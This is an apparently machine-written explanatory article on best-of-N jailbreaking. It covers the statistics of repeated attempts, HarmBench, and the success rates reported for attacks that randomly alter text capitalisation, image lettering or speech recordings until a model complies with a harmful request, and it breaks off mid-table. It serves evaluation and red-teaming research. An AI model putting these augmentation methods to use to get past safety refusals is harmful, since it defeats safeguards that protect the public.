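# Best-of-N attacks on text and multimodal AI models: how success grows with the number of attempts

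## Attempts, success rates and the simplest formula

A best-of-N attack tries to get an AI model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker sends the request up to N times, usually with small random changes to its form, and needs only one compliant reply. Researchers use the same procedure to test models, because a model may comply with a request only once in 100 tries, and a test with a single try per request would usually miss that.

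A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to comply with a request of this kind. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the model's own user attacks it through the inputs they send. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent's user may be the victim.

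### Why the same input gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. Two runs on the same input can therefore pick different tokens at any step, and a different opening word can lead to a very different reply.

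Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. Real Python explains that the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they become 75% and 25%, and at temperature 0.5 about 99% and 1%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should return the same reply.

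In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the leftover variation mainly to server load. Providers process many users' inputs together in batches, whose size depends on load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding errors depend on that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one ranks first.

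Users of some current models cannot choose the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the temperature setting can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Testers of such models cannot repeat the comparisons between temperature 0 and temperature 1 that researchers made on the models of 2024.

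### One attempt, and many

An attempt is one input sent to the model and the one reply that is judged. In a best-of-N attack, the input is normally an augmentation, which is a version of the original request with its form randomly changed, such as by odd capitalisation, but its meaning still recognisable. Sending the identical input again to get a new reply is called resampling.

A judge then decides whether the reply is a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes the reply and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. The paper distinguishes this working judge from the true criterion, which is whether the reply really is the kind of behaviour the tester worries about. Testers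 can rarely observe the true criterion directly, so every success rate depends on how well the judge approximates it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the paper that named the attack, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade the replies and then read the flagged ones themselves. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

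The name is slightly confusing because "best-of-N" already had a meaning. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, a user draws N answers to a question, scores them and keeps the best. This works only if at least one answer is good and the scoring program picks it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured these two conditions separately. On a set of mathematical word problems, a small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

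A best-of-N attack stops at the first reply that the judge accepts, or after N failures, so it has no ranking step. Its success rate is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of up to N replies. For someone solving maths problems, the chance of getting at least one good answer in N attempts is only an upper bound on the success rate, because they still have to pick out a good answer.

The attack also uses replies only to decide whether to continue. A refusal does not affect the next input, so the attempts are independent and an attacker could send all N at once. In an adaptive attack, each attempt is changed in response to earlier replies. For example, a second language model may read the refusal and rephrase the request, or a program may improve the input step by step. The fiftieth attempt of an adaptive attack can therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first, which is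 not true of a best-of-N attack.

### The attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

ASR@N = (requests with at least one success in N attempts) ÷ (all requests in the test set)

ASR@N is calculated over requests, not replies, which can make a large difference. Suppose a model receives 100 requests with 100 attempts at each, for a total of 10,000 replies. If 50 of the requests yield one compliant reply each, 0.5% of the replies are compliant but ASR@100 is 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading for this reason, since it suggests a share of attacks when the figure is the share of goals that the attacker reached. ASR@1 and ASR@100 measure different things about the same model, so a success rate is hard to use without its N.

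A tester who has recorded more than N attempts at a request can use all of them to estimate ASR@N. If M attempts include c successes, the chance that N attempts picked at random from the M contain at least one success is

1 − C(M − c, N) ÷ C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for instance, the estimate for N = 10 is about 19%. Averaging over requests gives ASR@N for the test set, and one long run gives the whole curve up to M. Brown and colleagues used this estimator, which comes from earlier work on code generation. It requires that the tester keep going for all M attempts and not stop at the first success. Hughes and colleagues, whose runs did stop, drew 100 random reorderings of the attempts they had recorded and averaged the results.

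### The formula for independent attempts

Let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. For a best-of-N attack this covers both of the random draws, the augmentation and the reply. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attack succeeds unless every attempt fails, so

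probability of success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work the formula for p = 0.01. The chance of success is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, although the ninetieth attempt is no more effective than the first. The halfway point comes at 69 attempts. Smaller values of p give the same curve, stretched out:

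| Attempts (N) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

As long as N times p is well below 1, the chance of success is roughly N times p, and doubling the attempts doubles it. After that the gains shrink, because the attacker has probably already succeeded. Any safeguard that leaves p above zero will eventually fail if the attacker keeps trying, but cutting p to a tenth makes the attacker send about ten times as many inputs for the same chance of success. That may be a serious obstacle or a trivial one, depending on how much time and money each input takes.

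The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Starting every attempt in a fresh conversation comes close to meeting these conditions. Resampling at temperature 0 does not, because the second reply is likely to be a near copy of the first. The conditions also fail when a provider suspends accounts after a run of suspicious inputs, and adaptive attacks violate them by design.

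The other assumption, that p is the same for every request, does not hold. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that p varies widely between requests and is extremely small for some of them. The formula still works for each request taken singly, but putting an average p into it does not give the ASR@N of a whole test set. The variation in p explains much of what is peculiar about best-of-N attacks, above all why measured success rates climb far more slowly at large N than the rates in any column of the table.

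### Where the method came from

The idea of repeating a request predates the name "best-of-N attack". In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that they could get harmful replies from openly available models by varying decoding settings, such as temperature, without changing the request. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team generated eight replies under each of 49 configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model then chose one reply for the judge, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that with 392 replies, even a request with a p of 1% yields at least one success about 98% of the time.

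In July 2024, Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling as a way to make models more useful. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem in mathematics and programming, and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right. They call the share of problems solved "coverage", which is the same quantity as ASR@N with a correct answer in place of a harmful one. For Gemma-2B, a small model, coverage on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On most tasks, coverage grew regularly enough for a simple curve to describe it.

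In December 2024 Hughes and colleagues used large-scale repetition to get past refusals, added the random augmentations, extended the method to images and speech, and called it Best-of-N Jailbreaking. They credit Huang's work as closely related. The attack needs no access to a model's weights or token probabilities and no search for a better input, yet it reached an 89% success rate on GPT-4o, then a leading model, with 10,000 attempts per request. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. By then, several people from the maths-and-code study and from the jailbreaking study had joined Schaeffer's team, which treated solving a problem and breaking a refusal as the same statistical question.

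### HarmBench, the usual test set

Most studies of best-of-N attacks take their requests from HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in February 2024. They wanted a standard evaluation because they had found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. To build it, they combined the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies into a summary and wrote by hand a list of behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. The 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that pair an image with text, cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment.

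Of the behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning short requests that stand alone. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 "contextual" ones come with background material that the request refers to. The remaining 110 are the image behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and reserved the other 410 for testing, with a rule against tuning on them. They also supply a classifier to act as judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this classifier agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does.

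In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of test inputs that elicit the behaviour. The model answers each input once, always choosing the most likely token. This saves computation and makes results easier to repeat, but it removes the randomness that resampling relies on. Studies of best-of-N attacks use HarmBench's requests but measure success with ASR@N instead.

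Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests, the standard behaviours in the test portion, which is a small number for fine comparisons. A change in the result for one request moves ASR@N by 0.6 percentage points. If the 159 were a random sample of similar requests, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, however many attempts they made on each request.

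## Results on text models

Hughes and colleagues tested eight text models from 2024. Seven were ordinary releases: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta. The eighth was a Llama 3 model that other researchers had retrained with a defence called circuit breaking. Newer models have since replaced all eight at the frontier, so the results below describe how models behaved in 2024.

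### How the test ran

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts for each of the 159 HarmBench requests. Before each attempt, a program altered the request's text by shuffling letters inside words, capitalising letters at random, and replacing a few characters.

Attempts on each request stopped when the judge, GPT-4o, accepted a reply, or after 10,000 failures. The program ignored replies that were very short or that mostly repeated the request, since the judge tended to mistake these for successes. People then checked the accepted replies. If they overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though its attempts had stopped early and a later one might have succeeded. This lowers the success rates somewhat, and Hughes and colleagues say it caused the plateaus in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

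### How averaging over reorderings shapes the curves

A run of this kind records which attempt first succeeded for each request. That number depends heavily on luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first success may come on the third attempt or the three-hundredth. Repeating the experiment many times would average out the luck but cost too much. Hughes and colleagues instead simulated the repeats with a bootstrap, which reuses recorded data as if it were new. They shuffled the recorded attempts at each request into a random order, noted where the success now fell, and averaged the success rates over 100 shuffles.

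If a request first broke at attempt n, its record contains n − 1 failures and one success. After shuffling, the success is equally likely to be in any of the n places, so the probability that it falls within the first N is N/n, or 1 if N is at least n. On average, a request that first broke at attempt 400 therefore adds a quarter of a success to the curve at N = 100, even though it had not broken by attempt 100 in the actual run. Requests that never broke add nothing at any N.

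This method is biased upward. A run stops at its first success, so the success always comes last and shuffling can only move it earlier. The averaged curve therefore lies on or above the actual one for every N below 10,000. For a single request with p = 0.1%, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is about 10%, but the bootstrap gives about 28% on average. The success rates for N = 100 below are thus probably too high, while those for N = 10,000 are unaffected. The estimator that Brown and colleagues used does not have this bias.

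The bootstrap also flattens the curve near the maximum N. By that point, almost every recorded success has already been counted in almost every shuffle, so the average can hardly rise further. The curve would level off there even if a longer run would have kept succeeding on new requests at a steady pace.

Hughes and colleagues based their error bars on the spread between the 100 shuffles. At N = 10,000 every shuffle gives the same result, so the bars shrink to zero even though uncertainty remains. A second run would succeed on a slightly different set of requests, and testing only 159 requests adds its own margin of error.

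### Success rates on the models of 2024

A single plain request almost never worked. It succeeded for one of the 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With random changes and many attempts, the success rates were far higher:

| Model | ASR@50 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
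| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 model and 52% of requests to the one with circuit breaking. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of over 50% on all eight models, but this is a slight overstatement, because the attack succeeded on 79 of 159 requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, or 49.7%.

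The models differed much more at small N than at large N. With 50 attempts, the attack succeeded about seven times as often on Claude 3 Opus as on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with 10,000 it succeeded less than twice as often. On the GPT and Claude models, between 53% and 71% of the eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, but only 22% to 30% did on the two Gemini models. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8 on Claude 3 Opus. A tester who stopped at 50 attempts would have found Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly immune, because most of the successful attacks on it took more attempts than that.

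Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attack better than the older Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o resisted it better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The experiment cannot show why, because the models in each pair differ in size, training data and safety training.

The same procedure also succeeded on many requests made through images or speech instead of text, though it worked less well with images than with text on the same model.

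### Reasoning models

None of the eight was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Such a model might be harder to attack this way because it could decipher a garbled request and then refuse it.

There is little evidence on how well the attack works against reasoning models. In the abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS version, Hughes and colleagues added that it is similarly effective against "reasoning models like o1", OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the abstract gives no success rate for o1. In an online discussion of the paper in December 2024, Hughes reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts on the smaller o1-mini, with a curve similar to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He had checked the successes only briefly by hand and found few false positives.

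He reported a success rate of nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini with the same number of attempts, and concluded that training for reasoning had helped slightly. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, so one comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Any protection was modest, since an attacker with 3,000 attempts still got a harmful reply from the reasoning model to more than two-thirds of the requests.

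### Later tests on other models

Three teams ran the same kind of attack again in 2026. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) stayed closest to the original in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made similar random changes to letters and capitals, also used 159 requests from HarmBench, and had two automated judges grade the replies. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attacks, including best-of-N, at equal numbers of attempts. They used all 200 standard HarmBench requests and had Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the replies. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly about a defence, but it also tests undefended models, using the attack code that Hughes's team released.

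| Study | Model | N | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 1,000 | 93% or 89%, by judge |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,000 | 98% or 88%, by judge |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | 100 | 54.5% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (2024) | 100 | 96% and 93% |
| He and colleagues | two gpt-oss models (2025) | 100 | 92% and 71% |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7,200 | 98% |
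| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 7,200 | 82% |

GPT-4o is the only model from the original experiment that clearly reappears in the one by He et al. With 100 attempts, their attacks succeeded on 54.5% of requests, compared with 49% for Hughes et al. The results agree well, given that He et al. used a different judge and a larger set of requests.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B agree less well. He et al. reached a 96% success rate with 100 attempts. Feng et al. needed 484 attempts to reach 95% according to one judge, and had reached only 88% after 1,000 according to another. The choice of judge may explain most of the gap, since the success rates from Feng et al.'s two judges differed by nearly 10 points on the same model. Differences of a few points between models in separate studies therefore mean little.

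With that caution, GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, looks no more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate at 1,000 attempts was 89% or 93% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 85% for GPT-4o-mini. People had removed false successes from the older model's results, which may account for the difference. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, also did worse than GPT-4o in the same test.

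On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 91% at 1,200 attempts and 98% at 3,600, after which it stopped rising. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 74% to 82%, with almost no gain after 4,800 attempts. These plateaus are hard to interpret because the intermediate figures look like averages over shuffled records, and such averages flatten near the end regardless of how the attack performs.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, on small open models from 2024. Most of these runs added random noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) and left the text unchanged. An attacker who can only send text cannot do this. Biroli set the strength of the noise for each model so that a typical request would succeed on 1% to 5% of attempts. The runs are useful for studying how success grows with the number of attempts, but the success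 rates partly reflect the chosen noise strength and do not show how well each model resists garbled text.

### The frontier models of 2026

Public evidence on the most capable recent models is much weaker. He et al. tested their own new attack, which combines random changes with other techniques, on models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 attempts per request. Their success rates do not show how well random changes alone would work. Twenty attempts also show little about success at large N, since the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro rose slowly as attempts increased.

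*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP, an adaptive attack, succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and that 247 of those successes came at the first step. Gains had fallen sharply by the third step. These figures are for well-chosen rewordings of a request, so they don't measure how often random changes to its letters would succeed.

No public test appears to have made thousands of randomly varied attempts per request against a frontier model of 2026. The 10,000-attempt curves from 2024 therefore remain the most complete measurements of their kind, and published data do not show how much success rates against today's leading models differ from them.

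### What the original experiment left out

Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini API because they reasoned that an attacker would do the same. That is reasonable for attackers with direct access to the API, but it doesn't apply to people who reach Gemini through a product whose developer has left the filter on. The Gemini results also don't measure how many successful attacks the filter would have stopped.

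The experiment also did not test whether a provider would let an attack of this size continue. On Gemini 1.5 Pro alone, the 80 requests that the attack failed to break could take up to 800,000 inputs, nearly all of them visibly garbled versions of the same few questions. He and colleagues point out that commercial providers limit how fast customers can send inputs, and that repeated attacks may lead to warnings or suspended accounts. An attacker who loses the account after 200 attempts achieves only the success rate for N = 200. People who run an open model on their own computers face no such limit.

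Every attempt was a single message, whereas a real attacker could lead up to the request over several messages or follow up a partial answer with further questions. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete but relevant information as a success, so their figures measure how often the model began to help rather than how often an attacker could have got the rest. They also put little effort into choosing the random changes, so a more carefully designed set might have succeeded on more requests with the same number of attempts.

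## Results on image and speech inputs

Many models now accept images and sound as well as text. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. A vision-language model takes images, an audio language model takes speech or other sound, and an omni-model takes several kinds at once. An attacker can write a harmful request inside an image or record it as speech, then vary the image or recording between attempts.

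Accepting image and speech inputs could make a model easier or harder to attack. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, argue that most defences assume a text attack, so refusals learned from text may fail when the same meaning is conveyed in a picture. But a model must understand a picture or recording to comply with a request in it, and models often understand these less well than text.

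### How a picture or recording reaches the model

A language model computes its reply from the embeddings of its input tokens. In early voice systems, a separate speech recogniser transcribed the recording and the language model answered the transcript, so background noise or a change of accent mattered only if it altered the transcript. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer designs drop the transcript. An audio encoder converts the recording directly into the kind of embeddings the model uses for text, so tone, speed and noise can all affect the reply. Vision-language models similarly use an image encoder for pictures.

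Unlike text, pictures and recordings also vary continuously, so a colour or a playback speed can take any value in a range. Hughes and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker effectively unlimited ways to speak the same request. But the number of variants rarely limits a random attack, since even a typed request of 50 letters has over a thousand trillion possible capitalisations. Success depends on how much the random changes affect the model's reply, and changes that the encoder ignores don't help. Continuity is more useful to an attacker who has the model's weights and can calculate which tiny changes to a recording will make the model more likely to comply.

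### Six models attacked through images

For the image test, Hughes and colleagues reused the 159 HarmBench requests, the judge and the human check from their text experiment. Each attempt showed the model a picture containing the written request, with random changes to the appearance of the lettering and background. They tested the six GPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2024, with up to 7,200 attempts per request.

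The text runs went to 10,000 attempts, so the headline figures for text and images are not directly comparable. For four of the models, however, the published results include success rates at 6,000 attempts:

| Model | Images, N = 7,200 | Images, N = 6,000 | Text, N = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 54% | 86% |
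| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 45% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 32% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | not given | 45% |

The attack did worse with images than with text on every model. On GPT-4o, it succeeded within 7,200 attempts on 56% of requests with images and 87% with text. The gap varied widely, even between models from one company. Claude 3 Opus was almost as easy to attack through images as through text (92% at 10,000 attempts), but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the success rate with images was less than half the rate with text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was easier to attack than Gemini 1.5 Flash with text but harder with images. Ranking models by their resistance to text attacks would therefore have been a poor way to predict their resistance to image attacks.

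### Why images did worse

Hughes and colleagues report the gap in success rates between text and images without testing what causes it. Part of the gap may come from how they counted successes. As with text, when the judge wrongly accepted a reply, the attempts at that request ended and it counted as a failure. The judge made this mistake more often with images, and its false-positive rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash was 22% with images and 3% with text. If this rate is the share of accepted replies that people rejected, about 13% of the requests in the image run ended this way, compared with 2% in the text run. Later attempts might have succeeded on some of those requests, so the 13-point gap on that model could be largely an artefact of the counting method.

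This cannot explain the results for GPT-4o, where the false-positive rate was 1% for both, or much of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the rates were 7% and 2% but the success rates differed by more than 40 points.

The kind of variation is a more likely cause. In the text experiment, the program shuffled and replaced letters in the request. In the image experiment, it kept the spelling intact and changed only the text's appearance. An image encoder that reads text well should produce much the same embeddings whatever the font or colour, so the model would still receive a clearly worded request that it has learned to refuse. If so, the difference between the text and image results reflects the type of random change as much as the modality. Putting scrambled text into the images would have separated the two effects, but Hughes and colleagues did not run that test.

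Poor reading of the images may also have affected these results. The tests used the lower-detail image setting for both OpenAI models, and some models described the picture instead of answering the request in it. A model that misreads a request can't comply with it, so weak vision looks like good safety in these figures. That protection would disappear as models' vision improved.

### Four models attacked through speech

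For speech, Hughes and colleagues had people read the 159 requests aloud, then randomly changed features of the recordings such as speed, pitch or background sound. They again allowed 7,200 attempts. They tested three commercial models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Realtime version of GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT's voice mode) and DiVA, an open model that academic researchers built on Llama 3 8B.

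| Model | Speech, N = 7,200 | Text, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 87% | 94% (Llama 3 8B, N = 10,000) |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% | 87% (GPT-4o, N = 7,200) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 58% (N = 6,000) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 45% (N = 6,000) |

The two Gemini models were more vulnerable to speech attacks than to text attacks. Hughes and colleagues report a gap of 10 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at 7,200 attempts, but their success rates at 6,000 attempts (59% for speech and 45% for text) suggest 14. With only 159 requests, a 10-point gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce, but correcting for the judge's errors would widen it. The judge made more false-positive errors on Gemini's replies to speech than on its replies to text, so more of the speech runs stopped early.

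A separate experiment also supports this. Hughes and colleagues used another model to write 164 openings, each meant to make a request more likely to succeed. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of the 164 worked better spoken than written, by an average of 28 percentage points. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 129 did, and the average difference was 4 points. They looked for features of the openings that would explain the difference, such as length or wording, and found none. Gemini's refusals seem to have carried over only partly to speech.

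GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern, with an attack success rate 16 percentage points lower for speech than for text at the same number of attempts. The comparison is rough because the Realtime service is a separate product that may have had its own safety training and input processing.

### What failed on speech

The best-of-N attack grew out of work on audio models, which Hughes and colleagues had found hard to break by simpler means. They published many of their failed attempts, which help show what random repetition adds.

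Altering a single property of a recording, such as its pitch, volume or background noise, raised the success rate on plain requests by at most about five percentage points. Changing the accent or tone of voice had similarly small effects on the Gemini models. Speeding recordings up more than threefold cut the success rate almost to zero on every model tested this way, probably because the models could no longer recognize the words.

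They also looked for one combination of changes that would work on many requests. Of 480 random combinations, none succeeded on more than 4% of requests to either Gemini model. Combinations built by hand from the most promising single changes reached 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A step-by-step search found combinations that helped on the requests used in the search but not on new ones. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly samples near its best results so far, showed no upward trend.

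The researchers could not reliably predict which recordings would work. They trained statistical models to predict success from the original speech and the changes made to it. The accuracy score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who cannot identify successful attempts in advance has to run the unsuccessful ones too.

Two more attack ideas failed. The Gemini models could not decode Morse code, which they identified only as beeps. They also refused when given a recording of gunfire or an explosion with a typed question about how to use whatever was making the sound, so refusals learned from text did transfer to audio in that case.

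Some of the random changes to the audio may never have reached the models. Hughes and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o's voice service used voice activity detection, which picks out the parts of a recording that contain speech. When they asked GPT-4o and Gemini to compare clips, both often judged clips with different volumes or echoes to be identical. GPT-4o noticed added noise and music but misidentified them, while Gemini recognised background music every time. This kind of filtering cleans up the signal rather than looking for harmful content, but it would weaken an attack based on random sound changes. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this is why their speech attack depended more on temperature than their text and image attacks did.

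The evidence for filtering is indirect. OpenAI had not disclosed how its voice model was built, and a model that can't describe a difference between two clips may still respond to them differently.

### Later tests with spoken requests

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest repeat of the speech experiment. They tested 12 audio models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 246 harmful requests. Plain requests succeeded 21.5% of the time when spoken and 17.0% when written. For best-of-N, they followed the original experiment and made 600 random variants of each recording. The average success rate was 54.2%.

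A successful attack took 57.7 attempts on average, less than a tenth of the 600 available. This average makes the attack look quicker than it was, because it excludes requests on which the attack never succeeded and includes some that a model would have complied with at once. Peng and colleagues fixed the number of variants at 600 and report one success rate for that number, so their main results cannot show whether the rate was still rising.

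Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, did vary N, but only up to 20. (They are not the Feng and colleagues who attacked GPT-4.1-mini with text.) They tested ten open models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so almost all the variation came from the recordings. Without an attack, 7.1% of requests succeeded. This rose to 22.3% with 20 variants that differed in sound processing, such as pitch, noise or echo, and to 45.8% with 20 variants that differed in how a synthetic voice spoke.

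The second set of variants succeeded twice as often, although it drew on only 3,780 speaking styles, compared with more than 55 million combinations of sound processing in the first. This supports the view that the effect of a change matters more than the number of changes available. But the speaking styles included ten languages, and only about one recording in seven was in English. Translating a request alters its words, so the 45.8% success rate partly measures how well refusals work across languages. The 22.3% rate for sound processing is closer to what Hughes and colleagues measured.

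*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found large effects from speaking style on open audio models. Repeating a plain spoken request brought no gain at first, but adding the StyleBreak method raised the success rate by 30.5% within ten rounds. The method also rewrites the request in emotional language and learns which styles to try, so it is partly an adaptive attack and its gains can't be credited to random variation alone.

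### Random noise and calculated noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of these results. The researchers added random noise to spoken requests for two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, and recorded a success rate of 0% on both. When they instead used the models' weights to calculate the most damaging noise of limited strength, the attack succeeded on 79% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 92% to LLaMA-Omni. They concluded that speech models are resilient to random noise.

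For a single attempt, this fits the finding that one change to a recording does little. It does not show that the models would resist thousands of attempts. Djanibekov and colleagues had no successes in 246 tries, one per question, which is compatible with an average success probability of up to about 1.2% per attempt. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. They also tried only one type of change, while the best-of-N attack combined several.

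The 0% success rate that Djanibekov and colleagues recorded for plain speech on Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni calls for some caution. Peng and colleagues also tested both models with plain spoken requests and no attack, and found success rates of 7.3% for Qwen2-Audio and 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni. The two studies used different requests and defined success differently. Djanibekov and colleagues counted replies that matched a target response, while Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how unsafe each reply was. The gap of almost 60 points on LLaMA-Omni shows that a success rate means little unless we know how success was judged.

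In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) converted 1,495 text jailbreaks into speech, played them to seven models and found that none was consistently robust. They then ran an automated search for changes to the sound that made refusals less likely, which reduced the models' robustness further. This adaptive attack falls between random and calculated changes, so it provides little evidence about random repetition. They mistakenly describe the work of Hughes and colleagues as purely text-based.

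### Spoken and written attacks on omni-models

Attackers who can both type and speak may have no reason to use speech. Chen and colleagues compared written and spoken attacks on five omni-models: four open models and a June 2025 audio version of GPT-4o. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. Plain requests averaged 0.04 in writing and 0.05 in speech, so all five models normally refused them in both forms.

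They then tried three attacks that reword a request, first in writing and then read aloud by a synthetic voice. The written versions averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, and the spoken versions between 0.45 and 0.70. Four attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. The lowest-scoring of these was the one most like a best-of-N augmentation, which edits properties of the recording such as speed and noise. It averaged 0.23 overall and scored 0.08 on GPT-4o.

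Even in speech, well-chosen words were thus more effective than changes to the sound. This comparison uses each attack as its designers set it up, rather than giving every attack the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues did not vary N, and they set the temperature to 0. An attack that scores poorly in such a test could still overtake the others after thousands of attempts.

### Later tests with images

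Two studies from 2026 compare text and images on newer commercial models. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. They collected one reply to each version, and panels of nine people rated how harmful it was on a five-point scale. Any rating above the lowest counted as a success, which is a low bar. Their earlier study had put the same English prompts to the previous generation of models:

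| Model (predecessor) | Text only | With image | Predecessor, text only | Predecessor, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 11.6% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
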